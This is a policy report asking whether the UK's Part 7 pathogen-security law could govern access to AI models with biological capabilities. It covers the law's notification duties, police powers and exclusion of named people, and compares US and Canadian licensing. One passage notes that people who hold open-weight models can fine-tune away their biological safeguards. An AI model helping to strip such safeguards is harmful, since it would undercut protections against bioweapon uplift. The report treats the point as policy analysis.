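# Would the UK's controls on dangerous pathogens suit access to AI models with biological capabilities?

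## The UK pathogen controls, AI models and the argument from one to the other

Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 is the UK law on the security of dangerous pathogens (disease-causing microbes, such as the anthrax bacterium) and toxins (poisons that living things produce, such as ricin). Parliament passed the Act as emergency legislation in December 2001, three months after the attacks of 11 September and weeks after letters carrying anthrax spores killed five people in the United States. Schedule 5 lists the substances covered. Part 7 places duties on the "occupier", the person or body in charge of premises that hold a listed substance, such as a university, a hospital laboratory or a company.

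According to the UK government's explanatory notes to the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2001), occupiers of premises that hold dangerous substances must notify the government of what they hold. They must also comply with any reasonable security requirements the police impose and, on request, tell the police who has access. The Secretary of State can bar a named individual from the substances or the premises.

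Part 7 is a notification regime with added powers of direction, though people often call it licensing. A licensing regime forbids an activity until the state approves it, whereas a notification regime requires the holder to tell the state before acting but not to get approval. A laboratory that wants to keep the plague bacterium must therefore notify the state and may then go ahead. The state controls the laboratory through the requirements the police can then impose and a minister's power to exclude people. Anyone who wants to "license AI models as we license pathogens" is therefore asking for tighter control of the models than Part 7 imposes on pathogens.

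Whether the UK's pathogen controls could also govern access to AI models that might help someone cause biological harm depends a good deal on what kind of thing a model is and who has it.

### Models, weights and hosts

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between nodes in a network. Training adjusts them repeatedly against examples until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and change it.

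A hosted model's weights stay on the machines of the company or institution that runs it, the host. Users send questions over a network and get answers back. The host can refuse requests, log them, close accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights. The developer can later take down the download page, but copies already made will still work.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data, usually far less than the original training took. Developers use it to make models safer, for instance by training them to decline questions about weapons. Anyone who has the weights can also use it to make a model less safe. Bengio and colleagues report that people can remove many of the existing biological safeguards from open-weight models, and that developers have not tested many of those safeguards thoroughly. A company that hosts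 a model can watch for attempts to get round its refusals, but a user who downloads the model can train the refusals away without such monitoring.

Two kinds of AI model raise biological concerns. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) distinguishes large language models, which offer information and planning, from biological tools, which help to design new biological artefacts. A general language model is trained on a wide range of text, including a great deal of biology. It can explain a laboratory method in plain words, or suggest why an experiment failed, to someone who could not have understood the original paper. A biological AI tool is trained on biological data and works in biological terms. For example, AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, and Evo 2 models and designs genomes. The output of such a tool may be a string of letters that means nothing to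 a layperson, and turning it into anything physical takes skill and equipment.

The distinction matters for regulation because different kinds of organisation develop the two sorts. A handful of large companies host the strongest general models, while many biological tools come from research groups that publish them openly, as is customary in science. Bengio and colleagues find that safeguards on the specialised tools tend to lag behind those on general models. The two are also getting harder to separate. Research groups have built AI agents that review literature, form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the data, and such an agent can in principle run a biological tool for a user who could not run it alone. Bengio and colleagues also point out that evaluations mostly assess one tool at a time, so they are weaker evidence of what several systems can do together. A regime that lists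 models one by one would have the same weakness.

A model is dangerous because of its uplift, which is how much it increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what they could do without it. An uplift study measures this directly. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with, for example, only the internet, and the researchers compare the results. The measured uplift depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the resources people have without the model. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the textbook, even if its output looks alarming.

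A lethal virus is lethal whoever holds it, but the uplift a model gives also depends on who uses it. The same model might help a novice far more than an expert, or the reverse. Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute over whether AI mainly enables novices or mainly makes capable people faster. Several companies were concerned enough to add safeguards to models they released in 2025, after they could not rule out in their own tests that the models would give novices meaningful help. How much uplift models actually give is part of the question of what controls would prevent.

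### Why the question is live in the UK

On 14 July 2026 ministers published a progress report on the UK's biological security strategy. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) includes, among its ambitions for the next twelve months, scoping options for legislation, partly to "proportionately mitigate dual-use risks from AI-enabled biological capabilities". ("Dual-use" means useful for both good and harm.) The commitment is limited, since the government undertook to scope options, with legislation to follow "as soon as parliamentary time allows". "Capabilities" could cover models, datasets, laboratory services or all of them. The same list has separate items on guidance on genomic data and on synthesis screening (checks by makers of synthetic DNA on orders and customers), including whether each should become law. The AI item therefore presumably covers something beyond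 those two, but the text doesn't specify what.

The report also concedes that the technology is moving faster than policy frameworks can adapt, leaving gaps in oversight. It describes threats shifting from physical security to digital and hardware security, which is awkward for Part 7, a law about premises and the people who enter them. It also announces a red-teaming project, in which people probe a system for weaknesses as an attacker would, to inform Home Office work on the safety and security of pathogens and toxins. The pathogen controls are therefore under review while ministers consider what to do about AI.

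That report came from Keir Starmer's government, which left office soon afterwards. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) noted that the government's legislative programme of May 2026 contained no standalone AI bill. *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, 2026), a Bloomberg story from 13 August, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that ministers under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, were considering new biological weapons legislation. One option was to amend existing law to require gene synthesis screening. Ministers were also weighing whether to intervene in partnerships between AI firms and academic institutions that hold large genomic datasets. None of these measures would regulate who may use an AI model.

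In October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, covered independent testing of advanced models, cyber defence and incidents involving AI agents, and did not mention biology. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The minister also conceded that the open distribution of increasingly capable models makes it impossible for Britain to act as an island, which matters a good deal for any scheme that relies on restricting access.

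Twelve days later, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a non-profit body with £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will first work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office accepts that AI could lower barriers to harmful activity, but it proposes no law on access. Part of the two companies' contribution is "trusted access" to their models, meaning entry to a company's own scheme for giving vetted users more capable or less restricted versions. The companies control access at present, and even a laboratory that the state set up for biological defence will be able to use the relevant models only because they have agreed to it. The July commitment therefore remains the nearest thing to a government plan for legislating on AI models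 and biology, though it commits the government only to looking at options.

### Five premises

The argument for applying the UK's pathogen controls to AI models starts from the observation that pathogen collections and capable models both have legitimate scientific uses and a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. In both cases, it seems sensible to ask who has access. The argument needs five premises to get from there to a workable regime.

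1. The state can list the dangerous models, precisely enough that a holder can tell whether the law applies.
2. Someone holds each listed model and can keep other people out of it.
3. The holder or the state can identify those who seek access and judge whether they are safe to let in.
4. The state can find breaches and punish them.
5. Keeping unvetted people out prevents more harm than it costs.

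Most of these controls are close to common sense when applied to a freezer of anthrax cultures in a British university. The organism has a name, the freezer has an owner, the university can identify the employees who have keys, and the police can visit. Whether the controls justify the burden they impose is more open to argument, but that burden falls on a fairly small number of institutions and their staff.

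A hosted model is similar in that a company runs it on servers it controls and can close a user's account. But the users may be strangers in any country, and the list would have to name abilities, which someone has to test for, instead of species. An open-weight model may have thousands of holders, none of whom is responsible for the others. A biological tool on a university's website could fall into either group, depending on whether the researchers released the weights.

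Some of the premises also depend on others. Vetting does little without custody, which here means that someone controls access to a thing and is accountable for it. If an equally capable model is free to download, the applicants a company rejects lose little. Enforcement needs a list, because nobody can breach a duty that doesn't specify what it covers. The premise about benefits and harms is more independent. Even if the first four premises hold, the scheme could be a mistake if it shut out many honest researchers to inconvenience a few attackers who could learn the same things elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week in early 2026. A check that wrongly excluded even a very small fraction of them would affect a great many people, unless it applied only to the riskiest requests.

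A premise can also hold for one kind of model and fail for another, in which case a narrower regime could still be suitable. This report therefore tests each of the five premises separately below, against hosted models, open-weight models and biological tools.

### Is the comparison a mistake from the start?

David Manheim, in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argues that the differences between biorisk and AI risk are much more compelling than the similarities. Pathogens attack human bodies, which change little and are increasingly well understood in medicine, whereas AI could do damage through computer systems, infrastructure, the economy and politics. He argues that defences against AI are largely theoretical, while those against pandemics are well explored and well funded. He adds that laboratories have safety standards and known organisations to report to, and that AI developers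 have neither. In the discussion under the post, he strongly opposes the general claim that "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are", because it ignores all of the specifics.

That does not end the inquiry here, because Manheim is comparing biological risk with AI risk as a whole, including the risk from superhuman systems acting on their own. He expressly sets aside the interaction between the two, which he calls a critical but different topic. Access to biologically capable models falls within that interaction. He also says that the differences alone are not enough to reject parallel approaches.

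A commenter on the post, who goes by Steve, gives a more general reply, that there is no fact about whether two things are alike overall. He and Manheim are very similar in cardiovascular physiology but probably quite different in their taste in films, and it is meaningless to ask whether the similarities outweigh the differences without a purpose in mind. An analogy is good when the two things are alike in the respect that the point depends on. On that view, the argument for transfer needs only the similarities named in its five premises, however much pathogens and AI models differ in other ways.

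This removes some of Manheim's contrasts but not others. The breadth of AI's possible targets no longer matters, because a person who uses a model to make a pathogen is still attacking bodies, and the relevant defences are still those against pandemics. His point about standards still applies, because it bears on whether a state could list dangerous models and detect breaches. That point is now somewhat out of date. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions that have begun to write some of those practices into law. But most of the practices remain voluntary, so an inspector could not enforce them.

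Manheim fairly replies that an ideal reasoner could separate the similarities from the differences, but that many people in the discussions he sees do not. The difference most easily missed here is that a pathogen does the harm itself, while a model only helps someone towards it. Someone who steals a culture of anthrax already has the agent, whereas someone who gets past the controls on a model has advice or a design and still needs materials, equipment and enough skill to use it.

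## How Part 7 of the 2001 Act controls pathogens and toxins

Part 7 concentrates on the buildings that hold dangerous cultures. The Home Office minister Beverley Hughes told the Commons that the clauses would improve security in laboratories and other places holding substances that terrorists could use as weapons (Hansard, 2001). Almost every duty falls on the occupier of the building, so a scientist who handles the anthrax bacterium every day has hardly any duties under Part 7 and does not need to apply for permission under it.

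The controls cover anything that contains or carries a substance on Schedule 5, such as a vial or an infected mouse. Regulations make some exceptions, which the University of Strathclyde's *Working with Schedule 5 Pathogens and Toxins* (2019) lists for its staff. They exempt medicines, pathogens that can no longer be grown, and clinical specimens that a laboratory keeps only until it has made a diagnosis and can dispose of them. They also exempt holdings of up to 5 milligrams of most listed toxins, but not of botulinum toxin.

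### Notice to the Home Office

In its current text, section 59 of the Act requires the occupier of premises to notify the Secretary of State (in practice the Home Office) in writing before keeping or using any listed substance there. The notice must identify the premises and the building or site they belong to, and regulations may require more information. The Act contains no power to refuse a notice and sets no waiting period, so a university could lawfully take delivery the day after giving notice.

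One notice covers the premises from then on. Under Part 7, a laboratory that already holds the plague bacterium can add Ebola virus without notifying the Home Office again, though it must warn the police first if they have ordered it to. The occupier can withdraw the notice once no listed substance remains there. When ministers add a substance to Schedule 5, an occupier whose only listed substance is the new one has a month to notify.

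The occupier gives notice by emailing for a form and sending it back, according to the Home Office's *Notifying your intention to hold pathogens and toxins* (2014). The Home Office passes the details to the National Counter-Terrorism Security Office, a police unit, which alerts the counter-terrorism security adviser in the local force. The adviser then contacts the occupier to make sure that suitable security is in place.

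### What the police can ask for and order

Under section 60, a constable (in law, a police officer of any rank) can require the occupier to supply information about the listed substances on the premises and how they are kept secure. This includes the security of the wider site and any steps the occupier takes to allow access only to people whose work requires it.

Under section 61, only a police officer ranked inspector or above can require the occupier to list everyone who has access to the substances, or to the room, the premises or the whole site. The occupier has a month to provide the list, which must give each person's full name, date of birth, address, nationality and level of access. After that, the occupier must keep out anyone who isn't on the list. To let in someone new, the occupier must send the police a supplementary list and wait 30 days, including the day the police receive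 it, unless the police agree to a shorter wait.

Under section 61, the police can use the 30 days to look into a person, but they cannot refuse anyone or extend the wait. If they find something worrying, they can talk to the employer or take the matter to the Secretary of State, who can exclude the person under section 64. If nobody acts, the person may go in once the 30 days end.

The police have more power over buildings. Under section 62, a constable can direct the occupier to take specified security measures by a set date. The Act does not list the permissible measures, so a direction could cover locks, alarms, record-keeping or anything else that affects the security of the substance. A direction can also require the occupier to tell the police before bringing in any other listed substance that it names.

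The Secretary of State can order disposal under section 63 if there are reasonable grounds to believe that security is inadequate and the occupier is unlikely to fix it. The order can set the method and deadline for destroying the material, or require the occupier to hand it over to someone else for disposal. This is the closest Part 7 comes to taking away a licence, but it applies only to material the occupier already has.

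### Excluding a named person

Section 64 is the only part of the regime aimed at an individual. The Secretary of State can direct an occupier to keep a named person away from the listed substances, the room, the premises or the entire site. The Secretary of State must sign the direction and believe it is necessary in the interests of national security.

Even when a ban applies to an individual, the legal duty falls on the occupier. A university that lets in a banned person commits an offence under Part 7, but the person does not. Part 7 also creates no register of banned people for laboratories to consult, so to keep someone out of every laboratory in the country, the Secretary of State would have to direct each occupier separately.

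An excluded person can appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeal Commission, a tribunal created by section 70. They have six months from receiving the Home Office's letter to do so, according to official guidance from 2014, *Appeal to the Pathogens Access Appeals Commission*. Three members hear the case, and under Schedule 6 to the Act, *The Pathogens Access Appeal Commission*, one must be a present or former senior judge. If the government relies on secret evidence, the person and their lawyer may have to leave the room while a "special advocate" represents them.

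The Commission applies the principles of judicial review. Broadly, it asks whether the minister reached the decision lawfully, fairly and rationally, and it cannot allow an appeal merely because it would have decided differently. A party can appeal the Commission's decision only on a point of law.

Occupiers have an easier test to meet. Under section 71 they can go to a magistrates' court (the sheriff in Scotland) within a month and argue that a demand for security information, a security direction or a disposal order is unreasonable in all the circumstances. The court can cancel or change the requirement. A university can therefore challenge the merits of an order to improve its locks, but a scientist excluded from the laboratory can challenge only the legality of the exclusion, even if their career depends on access. Section 71 doesn't cover the inspector's demand for names.

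### Entry, warrants and penalties

Under section 65, a constable can enter premises at a reasonable time to check security, after giving at least two working days' written notice. The constable can bring other people, search the premises and require whoever is in charge to answer questions.

The police need a warrant under section 66 to search without that notice. A magistrate can grant one if there are reasonable grounds for believing that premises hold a listed substance without a notice in force, or that the occupier is disobeying a direction on security or disposal. The police must also show a practical need, for instance that the occupier will refuse entry or that delay could defeat the search. The warrant allows them to use force if necessary and to seize anything they believe contains a listed substance.

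An occupier who breaches any duty or direction without reasonable excuse commits an offence under section 67. The maximum penalty is five years in prison, a fine or both after trial in a higher court, and six months, a fine or both in a lower one. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives the authorities materially false information faces the same penalties. Where the occupier is a company or university, section 68 also makes individuals guilty if they consented to the offence, connived at it or caused it by neglect. This applies to directors, managers and employees in charge of the premises or of access to the substances. The head of a laboratory therefore has a personal reason to take the rules seriously, which an ordinary researcher there mostly lacks.

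### Extension to animal pathogens

Section 75 allows ministers, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament, to extend the regime to toxic chemicals, animal pathogens, plant pathogens and pests. They can include a pathogen or pest that doesn't endanger human life if terrorists could use it to cause widespread damage to property, or significant disruption or alarm to the public.

Ministers used the power to make *The Part 7 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001* (2007), an order that applied the regime to a separate list that includes the viruses that cause foot and mouth disease and African swine fever. The order did not cover plant pathogens. *Amendments to the Anti-Terrorism Crime and Security Act 2001* (2010), a Home Office consultation paper, reported expert advice to keep excluding them because plant health law already controls them strictly. Section 75 covers only organisms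 and chemicals, so ministers could not use it to add an AI model and would need a new Act.

### A university, a virus and a new researcher

Suppose that a university wants to study chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread and which causes fever and severe joint pain. It is the first virus on Schedule 5 as the UK government publishes it. The university has never kept a listed substance in the building it means to use. (Health and safety law makes separate demands, left out here.)

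The scientist leading the project tells the university's biological safety adviser. On Monday 11 January 2027 the university sends its notice to the Home Office. Section 59 would allow the virus to arrive the next day, but the university waits to hear from the police. On 18 January the police give written notice of a visit, and on 21 January they inspect the building. On 25 January they direct the university to fit electronic locks and an alarm to the freezer room by 26 February, and to tell them before bringing in anything else on the list. The university has until 24 February to appeal to the magistrates. It decides to pay for the locks, and the virus arrives on 1 March.

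On 8 March a police inspector requires a list of everyone with access to the virus. The university has until 7 April to reply, and sends six names on 15 March. From then on it must keep everyone else away from the virus.

In May the university hires a researcher for the project. On Tuesday 1 June it sends the police a supplementary list with her details. The 30 days include 1 June and end on 30 June, so the university can give her access on 1 July, or sooner if the police agree. In the meantime she can start the job and read and analyse data, as long as she does not have access to the virus. If the inspector had never asked for the first list, section 61 would not have required her to wait.

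The researcher does not apply for anything. Her employer supplied her details, and she gets access on 1 July because nobody blocked it. She receives no certificate or clearance under Part 7. Any university she later moves to will have to add her to its own list if the police have asked for one.

If the police learned something alarming about her in June, they could raise it with the university, which might decide to keep her off the project. If the Secretary of State considered a ban necessary for national security, a direction signed on 22 June would require the university to keep her from the virus even after the 30 days ran out. She could appeal within six months of receiving the Home Office's letter.

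### How universities and police apply it

Part 7 came into operation on 31 May 2002, according to the Home Secretary's answer in Hansard (2004). University safety offices describe stricter requirements than the text of the Act contains. The University of Cambridge, in a 2019 leaflet, warns departments to expect "considerable expense and time" before the police adviser can "pass" their facilities. In a reminder to laboratories, the Home Office and the BioIndustry Association, a trade body, likewise say that sites must meet police security standards before they obtain anything on the list (British Pharmacological Society, *Legal obligations for laboratories holding certain pathogens (including viruses and bacteria)*). The Home Office even refers to a "Home Office issued Section 59 notification" in an answer to Parliament (Parallel Parliament, *Biological Weapons*), although Section 59 provides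 for no such document and the occupier gives the notice.

Universities probably pay for security measures before taking delivery because the police can issue directions as soon as a notice is in force. A university that took delivery first would soon be ordered to spend the money anyway, with a criminal penalty for not complying. The regime therefore works somewhat like prior approval, but this depends on police leverage and on institutions wanting to stay on good terms with their local adviser. A law for AI companies that copied only the wording of Part 7 might not produce the same behaviour.

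The security standards are mostly secret. The Home Office's *Amendments to Schedule 5 of the Anti Terrorism, Crime and Security Act* (2011), an assessment of planned changes to the list, explains that listed substances fall into three categories with different levels of physical protection, and that the details are classified. Every site must keep a full inventory, apply personnel checks, and maintain plans for site and information security. At Strathclyde, each laboratory also keeps a log book in which users record their name, the date, the quantity used and how they disposed of it.

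### How many sites, and how many visits

Nobody outside government can say with confidence how many sites the regime now covers. *Submission from the Government*, a memorandum from the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills to a Commons committee, puts the number of laboratories at approximately 400, using data to December 2007. Davison and Lentzos (2012) give the same number in *High-Containment Laboratories*, but they took it from the committee's papers rather than counting separately.

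The total has probably fallen since, but no later figure appears to be public. In 2011 the Home Office estimated that about 300 laboratories held no listed substance except one of four organisms that it planned to remove from the list. Ministers removed the four in 2012. The official figures are too inconsistent to give a reliable number of remaining sites. Subtracting 300 from 400 would leave roughly 100, but the Home Office consultation of 2010 counted some 302 laboratories that would leave the regime and 200 clinical laboratories that would stay in it because they sometimes hold other listed substances, which already makes more than 400.

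New entrants are rare. The Home Office counted 54 notifications in the nine years to 2011, about six a year. That is hard to reconcile with 400 registered laboratories, unless officials recorded the sites that registered at the start separately. Either way, the police dealt with a small, fairly stable group of institutions and could visit all of them.

Security advisers inspected laboratories every year, at least in 2011, though the Act sets no frequency. An adviser and a civilian colleague typically spent a day on the inspection and report, at a cost of about £377 in salaries and travel. The security measures cost far more, with the Home Office putting the capital cost at between £9,000 and £50,000 for a laboratory that needed new ones. A year earlier, the Home Office had estimated that a laboratory would save about £10,000 a year if it no longer needed cameras, access control and staff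 vetting. Some laboratories still told officials that they would keep their security after their organism came off the list, which suggests that they thought it worth having.

Results are harder to judge. The police rate laboratories on a "traffic light" scale, and the Department for Innovation, Universities and Skills reported that none was red, the rating for laboratories of concern. This is somewhat reassuring, but the police were rating compliance with their own advice, and the result is nearly two decades old. It also can't show how many thefts the regime has prevented. In 2011 the Home Office defined success as a lower risk of someone acquiring listed substances from a site, and no complaints of disproportionate measures. It planned to count notifications and complaints and to collect the advisers' assessments of compliance, none of which directly measures the risk of theft.

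### Prosecutions, exclusions and appeals

There appears to be no public count of prosecutions under Part 7, people excluded under section 64, or appeals to the Commission. Some sites have probably failed to notify, because the Home Office and the BioIndustry Association would otherwise have had little reason to send out their reminder. In the reminder, the Home Office describes its duty as securing the material quickly and effectively, and leaves any investigation of past failures to the local police. This seems intended to encourage sites to come forward, though it does not offer an amnesty.

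The missing numbers could mean that ministers have rarely or never used the power to exclude, or equally that they have used it quietly, since these are national security cases and the Commission can hear part of the evidence in secret. People debating similar controls on AI users therefore can't cite Part 7 as evidence that excluding named people works or that the power is abused.

The government has been secretive about the regime from early on. In 2004 the Home Secretary, asked about security in university biodefence research, declined to discuss details. Four years later the Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* complained of difficulty in getting details of high-containment laboratories, largely because of national security. The committee contrasted this with Switzerland, where the public can search an online database of approved projects that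 use dangerous pathogens. Security is a clear reason not to publish where pathogens are held, but a weaker reason to withhold the number of prosecutions.

A committee of Privy Counsellors under Lord Newton reviewed the whole Act and asked for regular reports on Part 7 to the Home Affairs Committee. In its 2004 reply, the UK Government agreed that continuing scrutiny was essential to making sure the measures worked. The Newton committee also identified two gaps. Diagnostic laboratories were exempt, and no security rules covered listed substances in the post or in transit. The government replied that it was already moving to include diagnostic laboratories and would consult on transport.

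Part 7 still has both gaps. Strathclyde's guidance, which the university last reviewed in 2022, lists the exception for diagnostic specimens, and the British Pharmacological Society notice confirms that Part 7 does not cover transport. The transport gap matters less than it did, because separate rules on the carriage of dangerous goods now deal with security on the road. A parcel in transit has no occupier in the ordinary sense, which may be partly why ministers dealt with transport under separate rules.

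### The Home Office's current work

In an undated answer on Parallel Parliament, the Home Office says that security around listed substances is "sufficiently high" and that it continuously reviews the policies and legislation with the police. In its July 2026 progress report on biological security, the UK government says the Integrated Security Fund, a cross-government budget, will pay for the red-teaming project, which is meant to inform "ongoing Home Office work". That could mean anything from new guidance for advisers to an amended Act. If the red team tests real laboratories and ministers publish even a summary, the findings would be better evidence of how well Part 7 works than the old traffic-light ratings.

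The same report promises a review of how easily people can get plants from which they could make lethal toxins. Ministers will consider regulation in line with recommendations from the inquiry into the 2024 Southport knife attack, whose perpetrator had also produced ricin. Part 7 doesn't cover the plants themselves, because it excludes toxins that nobody has deliberately extracted from their natural source. Someone who extracts more than the exempt amount at home becomes the occupier of premises that hold a listed substance, and commits an offence by failing to notify. But the regime depends on occupiers reporting themselves, so if they don't, the police have to find out some other way.

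## Notification, registration and licence: who would need permission for what

Notification, registration and licensing differ mainly in whether the holder may go ahead if the official who receives the paperwork does nothing. Under a notification regime such as Part 7, the holder may. Under registration, the holder must first appear on an official register, but the state has to enter anyone who supplies the right details and meets any fixed conditions. Under licensing, the activity stays illegal unless the official grants a licence, and the official can refuse an applicant who seems unsuitable, attach conditions, and revoke the licence later.

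Someone opening a café in England must register with the local council at least 28 days before trading, and the council cannot refuse. Someone opening a pub needs a licence to sell alcohol, which the council can refuse if the police or the neighbours object. Governments do not always use the terms this way. The United States "registers" laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens but can refuse them, so its registration is in effect a licence.

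### How close Part 7 comes to a veto

The University of Cambridge's *Schedule 5 (Pathogens and Toxins)*, a page for its staff, describes it as an offence to store or work with listed organisms or toxins "without prior permission". This misstates the law, because section 59 requires only prior notice. The error does little harm as advice to scientists, since the university wants staff to call its safety office first and the police will expect secure storage.

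Part 7 comes closest to licensing in how it treats new staff. The 30-day wait and the exclusion power together amount to a veto, because the state can stop someone it believes is dangerous before they gain access to the pathogens.

But under a veto, the state must find a national security reason to exclude someone, whereas a licensing official could refuse the same person for having no training or no good reason to work with the organism. A person about whom the police can find nothing gets access after 30 days under Part 7, but may well be refused a licence. This difference matters little in a British laboratory, where the employer has already interviewed the newcomer and checked their qualifications. Most customers of an AI company are strangers to both the company and the police, so the choice between a veto and a licence would determine whether most of them got access.

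### Regimes that require approval

Some other British laws do require a laboratory to get approval before it starts. Under the Specified Animal Pathogens Order 2008, nobody in England may possess certain animal pathogens without a licence. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, handles the applications. Both the order and Part 7 list the foot and mouth virus, so a laboratory that wants it needs a licence under animal health law and must also notify the Home Office. For this virus, at least, the Home Office can manage without a power to refuse because another part of government has one, but a version of Part 7 for AI models would have no separate licence to rely on.

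The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 combine notification and approval. They divide laboratory work into four classes by risk. For the lowest class, a laboratory notifies the regulator of its premises and can start once it has an acknowledgement. For the two highest, it must wait for consent. In *Catching bugs*, a study of pathogen rules and their lessons for AI, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) point out that the regulations require a risk assessment before anyone genetically modifies a pathogen. They suspect a gap, because a scientist can make a pathogen more dangerous by passing it repeatedly through animals, without modifying its genes directly. The regulations should, however, cover a legitimate laboratory that builds a virus from an AI tool's design, since that is genetic modification regardless of who or what produced the design.

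The US Federal Select Agent Program covers more than 80 pathogens and toxins, which US law calls select agents. It requires approval for the institution and clearance for its staff. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that the United States has no overarching biosafety law with enforceable penalties beyond this programme.

A US laboratory applies to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or, for agents that threaten farming, to a branch of the Department of Agriculture. Inspectors visit before the laboratory gets its certificate. The laboratory must appoint a "responsible official" to oversee compliance, and the FBI runs a background check on that official and on each person who will work with the agents. The FBI also checks the institution, unless it is a government agency or an accredited public university. A new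 researcher at a US laboratory that holds Ebola virus must therefore wait for the FBI to clear her, while in Britain she would only have to wait for 30 days to pass.

The certificate names particular agents, so a laboratory registered for plague must apply again before it takes in Ebola virus. The laboratory must renew its registration every three years, and inspectors visit between renewals, often without warning. If officials revoke the registration, the laboratory must stop using the agents immediately.

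Some experiments, known as restricted experiments, need separate permission, such as giving an agent resistance to a drug when that could make the disease harder to control. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite figures showing that laboratories made 113 requests about possible restricted experiments from 2014 to 2021. Officials decided that 20 of them met the definition, and refused eight. Part 7, by contrast, covers who has access and how secure the premises are, but not the scientific purpose of the work. Requiring permission for particular tasks might suit hosted models better than laboratories, because the host receives every request before the model answers it, whereas an inspector is rarely present when an experiment begins.

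### What "Catching bugs" would copy and avoid

Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the US programme is a good precedent for licensing AI, and would require a licence to develop the riskiest models as well as to release them. Most licensing laws cover the sale or use of a finished product, but pathogen licensing also covers research, because pathogens are dangerous to handle at that stage. They see a parallel in AI, because someone could steal a model before its developer released it. They would license only the highest-risk models, partly to avoid entrenching the largest companies.

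Their evidence that registration works is suggestive. Officials suspended or revoked ten registrations between 2003 and 2016, less than one a year, in a programme that had about 300 registered institutions in 2016. This shows that officials use the power, but not how much misuse they prevented. The authors also interviewed three former CDC officials, who all thought the process effective, though people who had worked on it might be expected to think so. The interviewees also reported that some laboratories never get through the initial registration. This is stronger evidence, because a notification regime could not have kept those laboratories out.

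The authors would also copy the programme's use of government inspectors who get regular training and outside advice, though they doubt that a government could hire AI experts as easily as microbiologists. They think checklists are useful where a hazard and its remedy are well understood. For AI, the checklists would be standard tests that the regulator keeps private and changes often, so that developers cannot train their models to pass them.

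The authors warn against relying on a list alone. The US programme covers organisms already known to be dangerous, so it misses new ones that somebody might engineer. It also grew in reaction to events, including the anthrax letters of 2001. They prefer Canada's system, in which a laboratory needs a licence for a much wider range of work with human pathogens. To get a licence for research, it must submit a plan for controlling the risks, including misuse. The most sensitive listed agents account for only 0.2% of the laboratory work that Canada regulates.

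The authors admit that it is hard to judge risks case by case when experts disagree about what is possible. One interviewee thought that CDC leaders were wary of doing so because their inspectors might lack the expertise and the agency could be blamed for a bad judgement. If nobody can assess a model's risks well enough, the authors suggest slowing or pausing development alongside licensing.

The proposals are mostly about the companies that train models. They make little use of the FBI's checks on individuals, the part of the US programme most relevant to controlling which users get access.

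### Developer, host or user

The state could require any of three parties to get permission: the developer that trains an AI model, the host that runs it or the user who asks it questions. One company is often both developer and host, but a cloud firm can host a model that somebody else trained, and a university can run one it downloaded.

A developer's licence controls whether a model is built or released to the public, but does not by itself determine who may use it afterwards. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer turn anyone away. Allowing publication would therefore be the last decision the state could make through the developer. In the United States, such a licence might also conflict with free-speech law. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to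 Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any regime for licensing them should include free-speech protections anyway.

The host is the nearest counterpart to the occupier under Part 7. Both control the place where the dangerous thing is kept, and both can exclude people and be held responsible if they fail to. A law would have to define the host carefully, because the firm that owns a data centre occupies the building in the ordinary sense but may only rent machines to the company that runs the model and manages the accounts. The duties should fall on the company that decides who gets an account, since the data centre's owner may not know which models its customers are running.

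Part 7 covers people who can get at the substance itself. Their equivalents at an AI company are the engineers who could copy the model's weights. A user never touches the weights, and is in roughly the position of a doctor who sends a sample to a laboratory and gets a result back without being on the laboratory's access list. If Parliament applied Part 7 to AI word for word, the police would vet the company's engineers but not its users. To restrict who can use the model, a new Act would have to treat asking it questions as a form of access.

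Suppose the controls applied to AI models, and a company hosts a listed model for designing genomes, with 4,000 users. The company notifies the Home Office, and an inspector then asks for every user's name, date of birth, address and nationality. The company has a month to collect them. After that, each new user waits 30 days for access. If 200 people sign up each week, the police will be considering about 850 at any time, whereas a university laboratory might send them one or two names a year. Anyone the police have not checked within 30 days will receive access anyway.

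The host could instead need a licence, with proper vetting of users as one condition. The state would then judge a few companies' procedures, and the companies would judge the users. This is closer to how the US programme treats laboratories, except that the FBI, rather than the laboratory, checks individuals. Licensing would also give the state a strong sanction, because a host that vetted carelessly could lose its licence.

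Users could also hold their own permissions, much as British gun owners hold certificates from the police. A biologist could then show the same certificate to several hosts without a new check each time. Part 7 provides no such certificate, so the government would have to create the scheme and decide which scientists qualify.

None of these arrangements works well for open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home is the developer's customer, the host and the user at once. A duty to notify would fall on everyone who did this, and people with something to hide would be the least likely to comply.

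### American practice in 2026

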